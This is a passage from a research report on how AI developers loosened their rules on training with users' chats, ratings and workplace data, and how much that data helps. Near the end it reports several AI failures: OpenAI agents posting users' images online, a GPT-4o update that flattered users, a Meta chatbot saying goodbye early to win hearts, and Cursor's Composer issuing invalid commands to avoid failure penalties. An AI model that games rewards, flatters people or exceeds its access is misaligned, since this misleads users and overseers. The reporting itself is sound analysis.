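Atlassian's terms that took effect on 7 October 2025 barred it from using customers' inputs to AI features, or the outputs they received, to train or improve its AI products "across customers" (Atlassian, 2025). Atlassian could still use a customer's data to improve that customer's own service, for example by learning which of the customer's documents were similar.

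Six months later Atlassian announced that it would do something similar. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data the company wants into two categories. "In-app data" is what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page or the comments on a Jira task. "Metadata" includes numerical facts about that content, such as how complex a page is, but also phrases and topics that many customers use.

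Some of those phrases come from people's conversations with Rovo. Atlassian gives "vacation policy" and "recap team activity" as examples. It leaves out rare phrases that might be unique to one organisation, removes names and email addresses, and combines the data across customers before using it. The change still loosened an explicit contractual promise, because these phrases come from prompts, which the 2025 terms had barred Atlassian from using for this purpose, although a phrase such as "vacation policy" reveals very little about anyone.

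Metadata contribution is on by default in every Atlassian plan, and only Enterprise customers can turn it off. In-app data contribution is on by default in the Free and Standard plans and off by default in Premium and Enterprise, but an administrator on any plan can change the setting. If an Enterprise customer moves to a cheaper plan, Atlassian turns metadata contribution on and gives the customer 30 days to review its settings before using the data.

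The Stack's headline, *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*, slightly overstates those users' exemption. Enterprise customers also contribute metadata unless they opt out, which their more expensive plan allows them to do.

Atlassian does not use data from government bodies, organisations covered by US health privacy rules or certain financial firms, regardless of how much they pay. This exemption does not cover educational institutions, even those run by a government. Anthropic's 2025 change, by contrast, did not apply to its education plan.

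Atlassian introduced the new settings between 16 April and 19 May 2026, then gave customers 90 days before the change on 17 August. A company on the Standard plan that did not want to share metadata could use that time only to buy a more expensive plan or leave. Bubbles, a site that collects links and short summaries, reports about 300,000 affected customers and a retention period of up to seven years, but it is a weak source for either figure.

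The data change appears to have taken effect on schedule. Atlassian (2026) gave the new customer agreement an effective date of 17 August. A later version starts on 1 October, but it does not appear to have postponed the change. ConductAtlas (2026) detected that version on 2 September, two weeks after the August version was due to take effect, and summarised it as adding a new category of usage-based products, with no mention of a delay to the data change. These documents show when the contract changed, but not when Atlassian first used the data.

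### OpenAI's unchanged default

OpenAI's main rule for consumers was already permissive in 2023 and has not changed. OpenAI's *User Content Opt Out Request* (2023) told users of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E that "we may use the data you provide us to improve our models", and let them opt out by filling in the form. OpenAI described the same arrangement in August 2026. Individuals can now also opt out in their settings and keep their chat history, according to another OpenAI page.

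The descriptions around that rule have changed, however. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it removed "any personally identifiable information" from data it intended to use to improve models. It now promises only to "take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data, which gives users a weaker assurance. The change could mean that OpenAI filters less thoroughly than it used to, or that the first statement was too confident, because no filter reliably finds every identifying detail in a long conversation.

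OpenAI has also extended its old rule to new products. In March 2026 its list of services for individuals included ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator. By August the page listed ChatGPT and Codex, a coding agent. Codex has its own control for training on "full environments", and switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't affect it, so a user who opted out years ago may have to look for a second setting. By adding products, OpenAI could expand what it collected without changing its general default.

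In 2023 OpenAI stopped training by default on data that customers send through its API. This was its clearest move towards using less user data for training, and it benefited organisations. The exclusion still applies, and OpenAI now invites these customers to share prompts, outputs or test data voluntarily, for a single project or a whole organisation. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason for the exclusion, because a hospital or bank would hesitate to build a product on a model if the developer kept patients' or customers' messages for training.

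In 2026, OpenAI reversed its policy on chats that use connected medical records. It loosened the terms by removing an exception to its general default, which stayed the same.

### The Stanford comparison

The other large developers are harder to track over time. King and colleagues at Stanford University made the most systematic comparison. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing safety practices. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

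To gather the 28 documents, the researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They also opened new accounts and collected whatever the companies showed people during sign-up and in the settings. They then sorted passages by hand into categories so that they could compare the companies, and a colleague reviewed each person's work. They took many categories from California's privacy law and some from European law, and added others for model training.

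The study's main finding is that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Five companies' policies support this directly, but the evidence for Amazon is weaker. Its policies did not discuss AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, which said Amazon might keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Inferring default training from that notice is reasonable, but the study's summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

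The six companies also differ in whether users can refuse. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a way to opt out. The table also lists one for Google, but according to the discussion, neither Google nor Meta gave users a clear route. The table specifies no mechanism for Meta or Amazon. Calling all six "opt-out" hides a large difference, because using people's data by default with no visible way to refuse is much worse for them than Anthropic's arrangement.

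Retention periods varied even more. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months, and kept chats for three years if human reviewers had read them. Meta would keep information for as long as it needed it to provide its products, meet legal duties or protect its own or others' interests. The study lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but also reports that every company seemed to keep at least some chats with no time limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

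Microsoft and Meta could also train on material from outside their chatbots. Microsoft used data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its social networks, though not private messages, so its training data could include material from people who had never used its chatbot.

King and colleagues studied companies' written policies, and a company's practice can be stricter or looser than its policy. "Not Specified" in their table means that the policies did not address the issue or were ambiguous. They note that several policies changed during the study. Anthropic's is the only change included in their results. The main text correctly describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, but one footnote reverses the direction.

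The study therefore provides only a May 2025 starting point for testing the prediction about direction for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. GitHub cited Microsoft's terms in March 2026, which suggests that Microsoft still trained on consumers' data then. This report has no comparable later evidence for Google, Meta or Amazon. The study did not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so xAI cannot count for or against either prediction.

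### Direction

The table compares the three changes with OpenAI's unchanged consumer default.

| | Anthropic | GitHub Copilot | Atlassian | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | Training only if the user opted in | No training on individuals' data (2025) | No use of AI prompts or outputs across customers | Training unless the user refuses (2023) |
| Later rule | Training unless the user refuses | Training unless the user refuses | Metadata and in-app data may improve products for all customers | Same rule (2026) |
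| Announced | 28 August 2025 | 25 March 2026 | April 2026 | No change |
| Notice | 41 days for existing users | 30 days | About four months | None needed |
| Default | On | On | Metadata on; in-app data on for Free and Standard only | On |
| Plans covered | Free, Pro, Max | Free, Pro, Pro+ | All plans, with exemptions for some sectors | Free, Plus, Pro |
| Who can refuse | Every covered user | Every covered user | In-app data: any administrator. Metadata: Enterprise only | Every covered user |
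| Retention | Five years instead of 30 days | No period in the announcement | Reportedly up to seven years | Some chats kept indefinitely (2025) |
| Stated reason | Better models and detection of misuse | Better suggestions; industry practice | Better AI features for all customers | More capable and safer models |

Since mid-2025, every change of default in this record has allowed more use of customers' data, and so has the change to OpenAI's health terms. These changes are all in the predicted direction.

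The support is weaker over a longer period, because GitHub first tightened its rule for individuals and then loosened it. In July 2023, individuals could still opt in to training, but GitHub later banned it completely. Copilot was growing throughout, and by April 2024 GitHub claimed millions of individual users and tens of thousands of business customers. If a growing stock of data were the only thing that mattered, GitHub would probably have kept its access to that data. OpenAI also chose to collect less while it was growing, when it excluded API data in 2023.

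The prediction is also too easy to satisfy, because nearly every successful AI product has gained users since 2023, so almost any loosening will have come "after the user base has grown". King and colleagues cite 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025, but OpenAI had set its permissive default long before it reached that size. To show that growth causes looser terms, a researcher would need to find that developers loosen them sooner when they grow faster, and four companies are too few to establish that.

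Imitation could explain the recent changes just as well. Anthropic and GitHub both adopted a default that their competitors already used, and GitHub gave this as a reason. A company that doesn't train on its users' data may believe it is falling behind rivals that do, however much user data it holds.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If developers are mainly copying one another, the changes will probably slow down now that training by default is normal. If developers are changing their terms because they hold a growing stock of user data, they will probably go on to remove the remaining limits, such as Microsoft's exclusion of uploaded files or Google's separate rule for teenagers. OpenAI's reversal on health conversations fits the second forecast, but it is a single case.

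### Plan

Companies that sell to both individuals and organisations fit the prediction about plan type well. Anthropic and GitHub changed the terms for individuals but not for business customers. OpenAI protected business customers in 2023 and left its consumer default unchanged. King and colleagues found the same division across the industry, which they call a "two-tiered system".

Atlassian's change clearly contradicts the prediction as stated, because it withdrew a protection from organisations that most of them cannot fully restore. Slack's earlier practice of training on workspaces' data by default had already shown that paying customers with business accounts are not always exempt from such training.

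Atlassian and Slack both have few individual consumers to collect data from. A company like Anthropic can collect plenty of conversations from people on consumer plans without upsetting the businesses that pay it the most. Atlassian could only get more data from organisations, so it gave the weakest terms to those that paid least. This supports the prediction's premise that customers with less bargaining power get worse terms, but it also shows that whether a customer is a consumer or a business is only a rough guide to their bargaining power.

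Bargaining power doesn't explain every exemption. GitHub exempted students and teachers with free Copilot plans, even though they had little revenue to withhold. It may have wanted to avoid a dispute with schools, or have judged beginners' code less useful for training. Atlassian's exemptions for government bodies and health organisations seem to reflect legal duties more than how much these customers pay.

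The prediction would fail for chatbot developers if OpenAI or Anthropic began training on business customers' conversations by default. Neither had done so by late 2026.

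## Whether new terms reach old conversations and feedback

When Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian loosened their terms, customers had already given them material under stricter ones. The comparison with the old platforms depends heavily on what happened to that material. Gracenote's main advantage over its rivals was the stock of listings that volunteers had typed in before the licence changed. If AI developers apply new terms only to later conversations, a user who dislikes those terms can stop contributing, and the change looks more like a new offer than a bait-and-switch.

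### One user's chats under Anthropic's rule

Anthropic applied its 2025 change and the five-year storage period only to "new or resumed chats and coding sessions". Suppose a user who had never agreed to training accepted the new terms on 1 September 2025 and left the training switch on, as it was by default.

In mid-August the user asked Claude about a tax bill and never went back to the conversation. The new terms don't cover that chat, so Anthropic still needs the user's explicit agreement to train on it.

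Another August chat was about a short story. In October the user reopened it and asked for a sadder ending. Anthropic's rule applies to whole chats, so the natural reading is that the August messages now come under the new terms too. There is also a technical reason to treat the messages together, since both Claude and a training example made from its new reply need the earlier messages to identify the ending the user means. Anthropic could train only on the new reply and use the old messages as context, but its announcement doesn't limit training this way.

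How much old material comes in this way depends on which chats people reopen. Suppose the user has 200 old chats and returns to ten of them. That is only 5% of the chats, but people are more likely to return to a long project than to a quick question. If the reopened chats are each ten times as long as the others, then

share of old text covered = (10 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 190 × 1) = 34%

Starting a new chat and pasting in the old text doesn't help, because the new terms cover the new chat.

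The user also deleted a chat about a family quarrel. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations for future training, though deletion would not change a model already trained on the chat.

In November the user switched training off, and a week later clicked thumbs up under a recipe. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may process content that users report through its feedback tools even after they opt out. By clicking, the user therefore gave Anthropic a conversation that the setting would have protected, and Anthropic can keep it for five years instead of 30 days. If the user then deletes the chat, it is unclear whether Anthropic's promise about deleted conversations covers the copy it stored with the rating.

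Overall, Anthropic's rule is evidence against the prediction that new terms will apply to old conversations. The company excluded most of the conversations it already held, and users who know the rule can keep old chats out by not reopening them. But many users probably don't know the rule, and reopening a chat doesn't feel like giving permission.

### Old code and old pages

GitHub told Copilot users that it would "begin" using their interaction data on 24 April 2026. This most naturally means interactions from that day onwards, but the date only specifies when the use starts, so it doesn't rule out training on data collected earlier.

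Even on that reading, much of the material may be old. When a programmer opens a file from 2021 and asks Copilot for help, the code around the cursor becomes part of a new interaction. So a limit based on interaction date protects old material less with a coding assistant than with a chatbot, where people mostly type new text.

Atlassian's case is closer to the platform cases, because its customers keep years of work in Jira and Confluence. Atlassian announced that from 17 August 2026 it would use eligible data according to each customer's settings at that time. It counts the text of Confluence pages as in-app data, whatever their date. Its customer agreement that took effect in October defines customer data just as broadly, as "any data, content or materials" that customers provide through its cloud products.

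The uses Atlassian describes also suggest that older pages are included. The examples in its *What types of data does my organization contribute?* include a score for how similar two Confluence pages are and an assistant that can tell whether "ML" means machine learning or maximum load at a particular company. Both would work better with a customer's whole archive than with only the pages its staff have written since August.

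Some evidence suggests a narrower reading, in which a page enters the system only when someone writes or edits it. Atlassian explains the process using the example of a new Jira task, which its system sorts into metadata and in-app data when someone adds it. If a customer creates a new space, a separate area within an app, use of its data begins at once, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*. But both passages explain what happens to new work, and neither excludes old work.

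Atlassian revised *Data practices built for responsible AI* after the change took effect, but the document still has no cut-off date. By December 2026 the company's FAQ had nearly 50 entries, none of them about content from before the change. The terms therefore appear to let Atlassian use pages from before August 2026, although the company has not clearly confirmed that it does.

If Atlassian does use those pages, the change is retroactive in the strict sense. The 2025 ban on using AI inputs across customers may have covered some of those pages, because Atlassian counted any content that a customer "makes available to" an AI feature as input. An old page that the Rovo assistant had read would arguably count.

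Atlassian's customer agreement limits when new terms take effect. They apply to free customers from the date in Atlassian's notice, and normally to paying customers from their next order or renewal. Atlassian can apply them to paying customers sooner if they reflect a new product feature, but a customer who objects then has 30 days to cancel and get a refund for the rest of the term. These rules give paying customers time to leave, but they don't restrict which pages the new terms cover once in effect.

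Trello, Atlassian's app for organising tasks on boards, may provide a clearer test. Atlassian does not yet use Trello data to improve its products for other customers because Trello has no contribution settings, but the company expects to add them. Some boards will be many years old by then. If Atlassian excludes those older boards, the narrow reading of the 2026 change will look more plausible.

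OpenAI's default already covered ordinary chats, so they don't test the prediction. The best support for it is Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Confluence, and the clearest counterexample is Anthropic, a chatbot developer. The difference makes commercial sense, because much of the value of a company's Confluence site is in pages that staff wrote long ago, while a popular chatbot receives new conversations every day.

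### Why a rating has its own rule

To train on a thumbs up, a developer needs the answer the user liked, the request that led to it, and often the earlier messages, so the feedback button has to send more than a click. If the request was "make it shorter", for example, nobody can judge the reply without seeing the longer version.

Developers can also argue that a rating is a deliberate act. Someone who has refused training may still want to report one bad answer, and a rule that blocked the report would frustrate them. That argument is reasonable if people know what they are sending. But a thumbs icon looks like the "like" button on a social network, so people may not realize that clicking it can send the developer a private conversation.

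The broad wording of these rules probably comes partly from older software contracts. Atlassian, for example, may use customers' feedback and suggestions about its products "without restriction or obligation". This lets a software company build a feature without owing anything to the customer who proposed it. Atlassian can keep using suggestions after the contract ends, although it promises to delete the customer's own data then unless the law prevents it. This is sensible for feature requests, which rarely contain anything private. But when a chatbot developer applies similar wording to ratings, it can get a whole conversation that may include private matters, such as a user's divorce.

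OpenAI and Anthropic can both train on a chat that a user has rated, even if the user has opted out of training. Anyone who wants to keep all their chats out of training therefore has to avoid the thumbs buttons as well as change the setting.

A developer could intrude less by counting thumbs ratings to see which of two models people prefer, then asking separately for permission to keep the conversation. It would collect fewer training examples, because some people would say no. But if a user had already refused training, agreeing to that separate request would be much better evidence of consent than clicking a thumb.

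Ratings can also bring old chats into training, despite the limit to new or resumed chats. As Anthropic's rule is worded, a user who clicks thumbs up today on an answer from 2024 submits new feedback that includes the conversation. Anthropic's exception for feedback is older than its 2025 terms, so this isn't a retroactive change.

### Conversations flagged for safety review

Safety review is different because the user doesn't choose it. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations applies even if the user has opted out, but it predates the 2025 terms, so it isn't a retroactive change either.

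A good argument for not letting people refuse training on their conversations is that anyone planning a scam would switch it off. The safety classifiers would have few real scams to learn from.

But the exception also catches people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledged this indirectly when it told users that their data would make its systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". Harmful chats are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier could flag mostly harmless ones. In an invented example, 100 chats out of 100,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest:

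harmful chats flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

harmless chats flagged = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

About 92% of the flagged chats would then be harmless. Anthropic's real error rates may be much lower, and the company may discard wrongly flagged chats after review. Still, a user who has refused training cannot assume that the exception covers only dangerous conversations.

### What deletion leaves in a trained model

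Deleting a stored chat is easy compared with removing its influence from a model, because each step of training builds on the steps before it. A model with a single parameter is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (example − old value)

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training example. The user's example of 10 moves it to 5, and someone else's example of 4 then moves it to 4.5. If the user asks the company to delete the 10, and the company subtracts the 5 that this example added, the parameter becomes −0.5. Without the user's example, it would have ended at 2.

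Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the second step started from a value that the user's example had already changed. The company could work out the correction by hand in this tiny model, but a large language model has billions of parameters, and each training step depends in a complicated way on all the earlier ones.

The reliable way to remove a deleted chat's influence from a model is to go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on that chat and repeat all the later training without it. If the chat was used near the start of training, the developer has to repeat nearly the whole run. Doing this for every user who deletes a conversation would be far too expensive, so a developer would have to process many deletions together.

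"Unlearning" means adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This could be much cheaper than retraining from scratch without the data, but it is hard to verify. The most direct check is to compare the adjusted model with a retrained one, which requires the expense that unlearning was meant to avoid.

For most conversations, the remaining effect is probably too small for the user to care about. It matters more if the chat contained something rare and private, such as an unusual name next to a diagnosis, because a model could conceivably repeat it.

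Atlassian promises much more than Anthropic, which leaves chats in the models it has already trained. If a customer opts out or deletes an app, Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* says the company will remove page text and other in-app data from its shared datasets within 30 days, and content attributes (figures such as a page's readability score) within 90 days. Atlassian also promises to "retrain any models previously trained on that data".

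An Enterprise customer that switched off both kinds of data on 1 October 2026 could therefore expect its page text to be gone from those datasets by 31 October and its content attributes by 30 December. Atlassian may still keep material it has combined across customers, such as common search phrases, for up to seven years, on the grounds that it no longer belongs to any identifiable customer.

The promise protects customers on cheaper plans less, because they cannot switch off metadata, which includes attributes Atlassian derives from the content of their pages. Atlassian can still calculate a page's readability, for example, after the customer has stopped it from using the text. To stop this too, the customer has to delete the app or site, or buy the Enterprise plan.

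Atlassian's promise to retrain its models has no deadline. Carey (2026), in *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, reported that the company would retrain them within 90 days, but in Atlassian's own wording the 90 days apply to removing content attributes from its datasets. Because software companies replace their models regularly anyway, Atlassian could arguably keep its promise by leaving the customer's data out of the next version, whenever that is ready.

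Even so, Atlassian accepts that an opt-out should affect models as well as stored files. It may be able to afford this because a model that ranks search results is usually much smaller than a leading chatbot, so its commitment is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same at a reasonable cost.

### The 53 images

A user's files can also be exposed after the user has allowed training, without any change of terms. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the links were not publicly listed and that OpenAI had most of the images taken down. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that 53 may be the number of users,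 some of whom could have uploaded several pictures.

The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains on consumers' data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reported that the images were eligible because the users "had not opted out", whereas The Brussels Times wrote that they had agreed to training. Since OpenAI trains by default, both descriptions can fit the same person, but the first is more informative because somebody who never opened the settings agreed only by accepting the terms.

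OpenAI tries to anonymize the data by removing account details before training and then filtering out names, contact details and account numbers. The company said publicly that it could not connect the images with the accounts they came from, but a photograph of a face can identify someone without a name. OpenAI declined to tell reporters whether the pictures showed real people, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details might survive the process and leak while a model was working.

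OpenAI called the posting of the images "not an appropriate use of this data," but it still regards training on them as legitimate. The incident is poor evidence that developers will loosen their terms, because OpenAI had not decided to publish anything and condemned what its agents did.

It is better evidence of how much a permission to train can come to cover. A person who left the training setting on in 2023 might have imagined that their pictures would only be used to adjust a model's parameters. By 2026 OpenAI was also giving users' images to agents that could access outside websites. The company needed no new terms to do this, so the old permission exposed people to a risk few could have foreseen when they gave it.

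If OpenAI really cannot trace an anonymised image back to an account, it presumably cannot warn the person whose picture its agents posted. It would also have trouble finding the training copy if that person later deleted the original chat. A developer that wants to honour deletions has to keep some link between the user and the data until training begins, which makes the data less anonymous.

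## How much developers gain from users' conversations and ratings

A developer has little reason to loosen its terms unless users' data improves its models more than other data could. The enclosure argument depends on this gain being large. Published measurements provide fairly good evidence of a large gain for coding assistants, but much weaker evidence for general conversation.

### What real use adds to public text

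King and colleagues attribute developers' interest in chats partly to a shortage of text. Developers admit they have already collected as much English-language text from the web as they can, which encourages them to turn to their own customers' chats. Chats also show work in progress, which published text mostly leaves out.

GitHub ran into this problem when it built a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. GitHub says it first trained a model on the company's pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a general model without the extra training. Pull requests don't record abandoned attempts, the order of edits, or the moments when it is best to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and a model trained on those sessions outperformed the general models.

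Users' corrections are useful too. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent makes training examples from the code programmers type after rejecting suggestions from its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. When the assistant suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text on either side. Once the programmer moves on, it treats the code now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. Another model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion.

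Chat feedback is concentrated in long conversations. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages retried a request and included feedback. The overall share of messages with feedback is less certain. Jin and colleagues found it in 26.5% of all messages, which works out to about 36% of follow-ups. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found feedback in only about 18%, nearly all of it negative. Jin and colleagues also counted clarifications and refined requests as feedback, which may explain much of the gap.

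### GitHub's claim and the figures it left out

When GitHub announced that it would train on individuals' Copilot data, it cited its own results as evidence. It said that over the past year it had used interaction data from Microsoft employees and had seen "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", meaning that programmers accepted a larger share of suggestions. GitHub did not give the size of the increase, so the gain could have been trivial or very large. It also did not disclose the starting rate, the languages, the model it used for comparison, the number of employees or the amount of data.

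Even an exact acceptance rate can mislead, because a model can raise it by making fewer suggestions. Cursor reported that one new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes, then

accepted suggestions = 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times the old number

Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the "28%" figure.

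Tencent published the kind of figures that GitHub left out. Over five months, the rate at which its own programmers accepted the assistant's suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of code the assistant wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Tencent's engineers kept improving their filters and the mix of examples throughout, so the rise reflects their work as well as the data. They also did not test whether the same number of new examples from another source would have helped as much.

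Tencent then gave the model to outside users. Their acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a version trained only on conventional examples. This weakens GitHub's case for needing its customers' data, because outside users benefited from a model trained on the work of Tencent's own staff.

Tencent didn't need much of that work either. Its main training set had 50,000 examples, while about 10,000 staff each made 273 requests a day:

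50,000 / (10,000 × 273) = 1.8% of one day's requests

Filtering discards many requests, but a company with thousands of programmers could probably collect such a set quickly. GitHub could argue that outside programmers work on a wider range of problems. Tencent's model also kept improving on an automatic test as the number of Python examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000, so more data may still be useful.

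Cursor measured whether the model's edits stayed in the user's code, which is a stricter outcome. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a live comparison, training on users' reactions made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process every few hours.

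### Smaller gains in general conversation

Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, to prefer answers that it had rewritten in response to users' complaints. An OpenAI model then judged its answers against ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A control version, which wrote new answers without seeing the complaints, reached 46.3%:

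total gain = 52.0 − 32.5 = 19.5 points

gain from the complaints = 52.0 − 46.3 = 5.7 points

Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what users had said about the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the complaints added only half a point. But both versions were trained on real users' requests, so the comparison does not measure how much the requests themselves helped.

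Kleine Buening and colleagues tested four small models before and after training on 14,000 real conversations. One model's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. These before-and-after results show that ordinary chats can help, but not that they help more than other data would.

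*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) bears more directly on a developer's choice. The researchers took conversations in which users had complained and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, for better answers, showing it either the complaint or only the original request. They then trained weaker models on the answers.

With Vicuna, one of these models, and WildChat conversations, seeing the complaint raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On harder questions from real users, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 Vicuna scored before this training. One possible reason is that complaints often add wishes missing from the request, so the model learns to guess at them instead of following clear instructions. A developer that already has a strong model may therefore gain more from that model's fresh answers than from users'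 complaints about an old model.

Users' reactions look more valuable as a replacement for paid raters. Peng and colleagues used 186,000 real interactions to train a reward model, which scores other models' answers. On a hard test of whether style misleads the scorer, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On an easier general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model.

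Peng and colleagues also found that with the same amount of data, feedback from more people produced a better reward model. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 1,268 users with ten. Developers therefore have a reason to want a little data from everyone instead of a lot from a few enthusiasts, and training on user data by default gives them that.

### When users like the wrong answer

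Meta trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's messages users would react to with a heart, then used the predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight on hearts produced 9.7% more of them and a heavier weight produced 28% more. Hearts were rare, however, so the 28% increase only raised the rate from about 1 to roughly 1.28 per 1,000 messages.

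The chatbot also became less helpful. A separate score, based on paid experts' judgements, fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavier one. People often give a heart when they end a friendly conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes to people who had not finished talking. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT more flattering, was a more public failure. OpenAI concluded that the update had weakened the influence of the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

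An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on ratings, then

honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

With a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer scores 0.63. Raising the weight to 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.69 to 0.68, so training starts to favour flattery even though nobody at the company wanted it.

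Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it shared a bias with the reward it was meant to check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

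OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and sometimes to let volunteers try new models first. It kept using ratings, but in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring that requires following how people use ChatGPT over weeks or months, so the failure may have given OpenAI a reason to collect more data.

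Ratings can also penalise a model for being right, because users often complain when it correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints among their 186,000 examples. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's score for recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Liu and colleagues found the opposite error, in which users praised a model for breaking its safety rules to encourage it to do so again. This is a simple way to manipulate a system that learns from praise.

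Users' politeness can also make their conversations misleading as training data. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied the user. In one version, polite thanks counted as approval, and three of the five runs collapsed after a single night's training. In another experiment, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it was trained on were failures that they had thanked it for. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has much the same difficulty judging the answer.

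Models can also exploit the feedback system. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its coding model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

All of this reduces the value of raw feedback. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with a quality filter and 2.5 points without one. A company therefore cannot improve a model much just by collecting more ratings. It also needs the staff, computing power and other data to work out which ratings to trust.

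### Whether other data can replace it

Coding has some of the best substitutes for user data, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists more complex environments among the reasons for that version's improvement. *SERA* (2026) names model-generated data and reinforcement learning as the two main ways to produce training records for coding agents, and neither requires a customer's private session.

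Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this by turning recorded coding sessions into simulated users that can respond when a new agent does something the original one did not. So far the method is used to compare agents, and it still needs real sessions to imitate. If it became good enough for training, a developer might need only a limited set of recordings from people who had agreed to share them.

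Paid experts can judge whether an answer is correct, and at Meta they found a loss that did not show up in users' heart ratings. But they are expensive, and they often work from artificial requests. Licensed archives, such as the forum posts that Reddit sells, are also a poor substitute because they supply knowledge and finished answers but do not show where a developer's own model failed or how its user fixed the mistake.

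Meta's experience suggests that collecting data from employees may cause a company more trouble than collecting it from millions of scattered customers, because employees can organise and complain to their managers. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. It explained that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the plan, and Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. Later in June it paused the programme after sensitive data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described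 the programme as suspended in September.

Companies' choices are probably the best evidence on whether other sources can substitute for user data. Before 2026, GitHub was already using staff data, model-generated examples and automatic graders, but it still decided to train on individual customers' data. Cursor uses simulated environments alongside live user sessions. Both companies seem to supplement user data with these substitutes rather than replace it, although a company may also collect user data simply because it costs little.

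### Coding agents that record whole tasks

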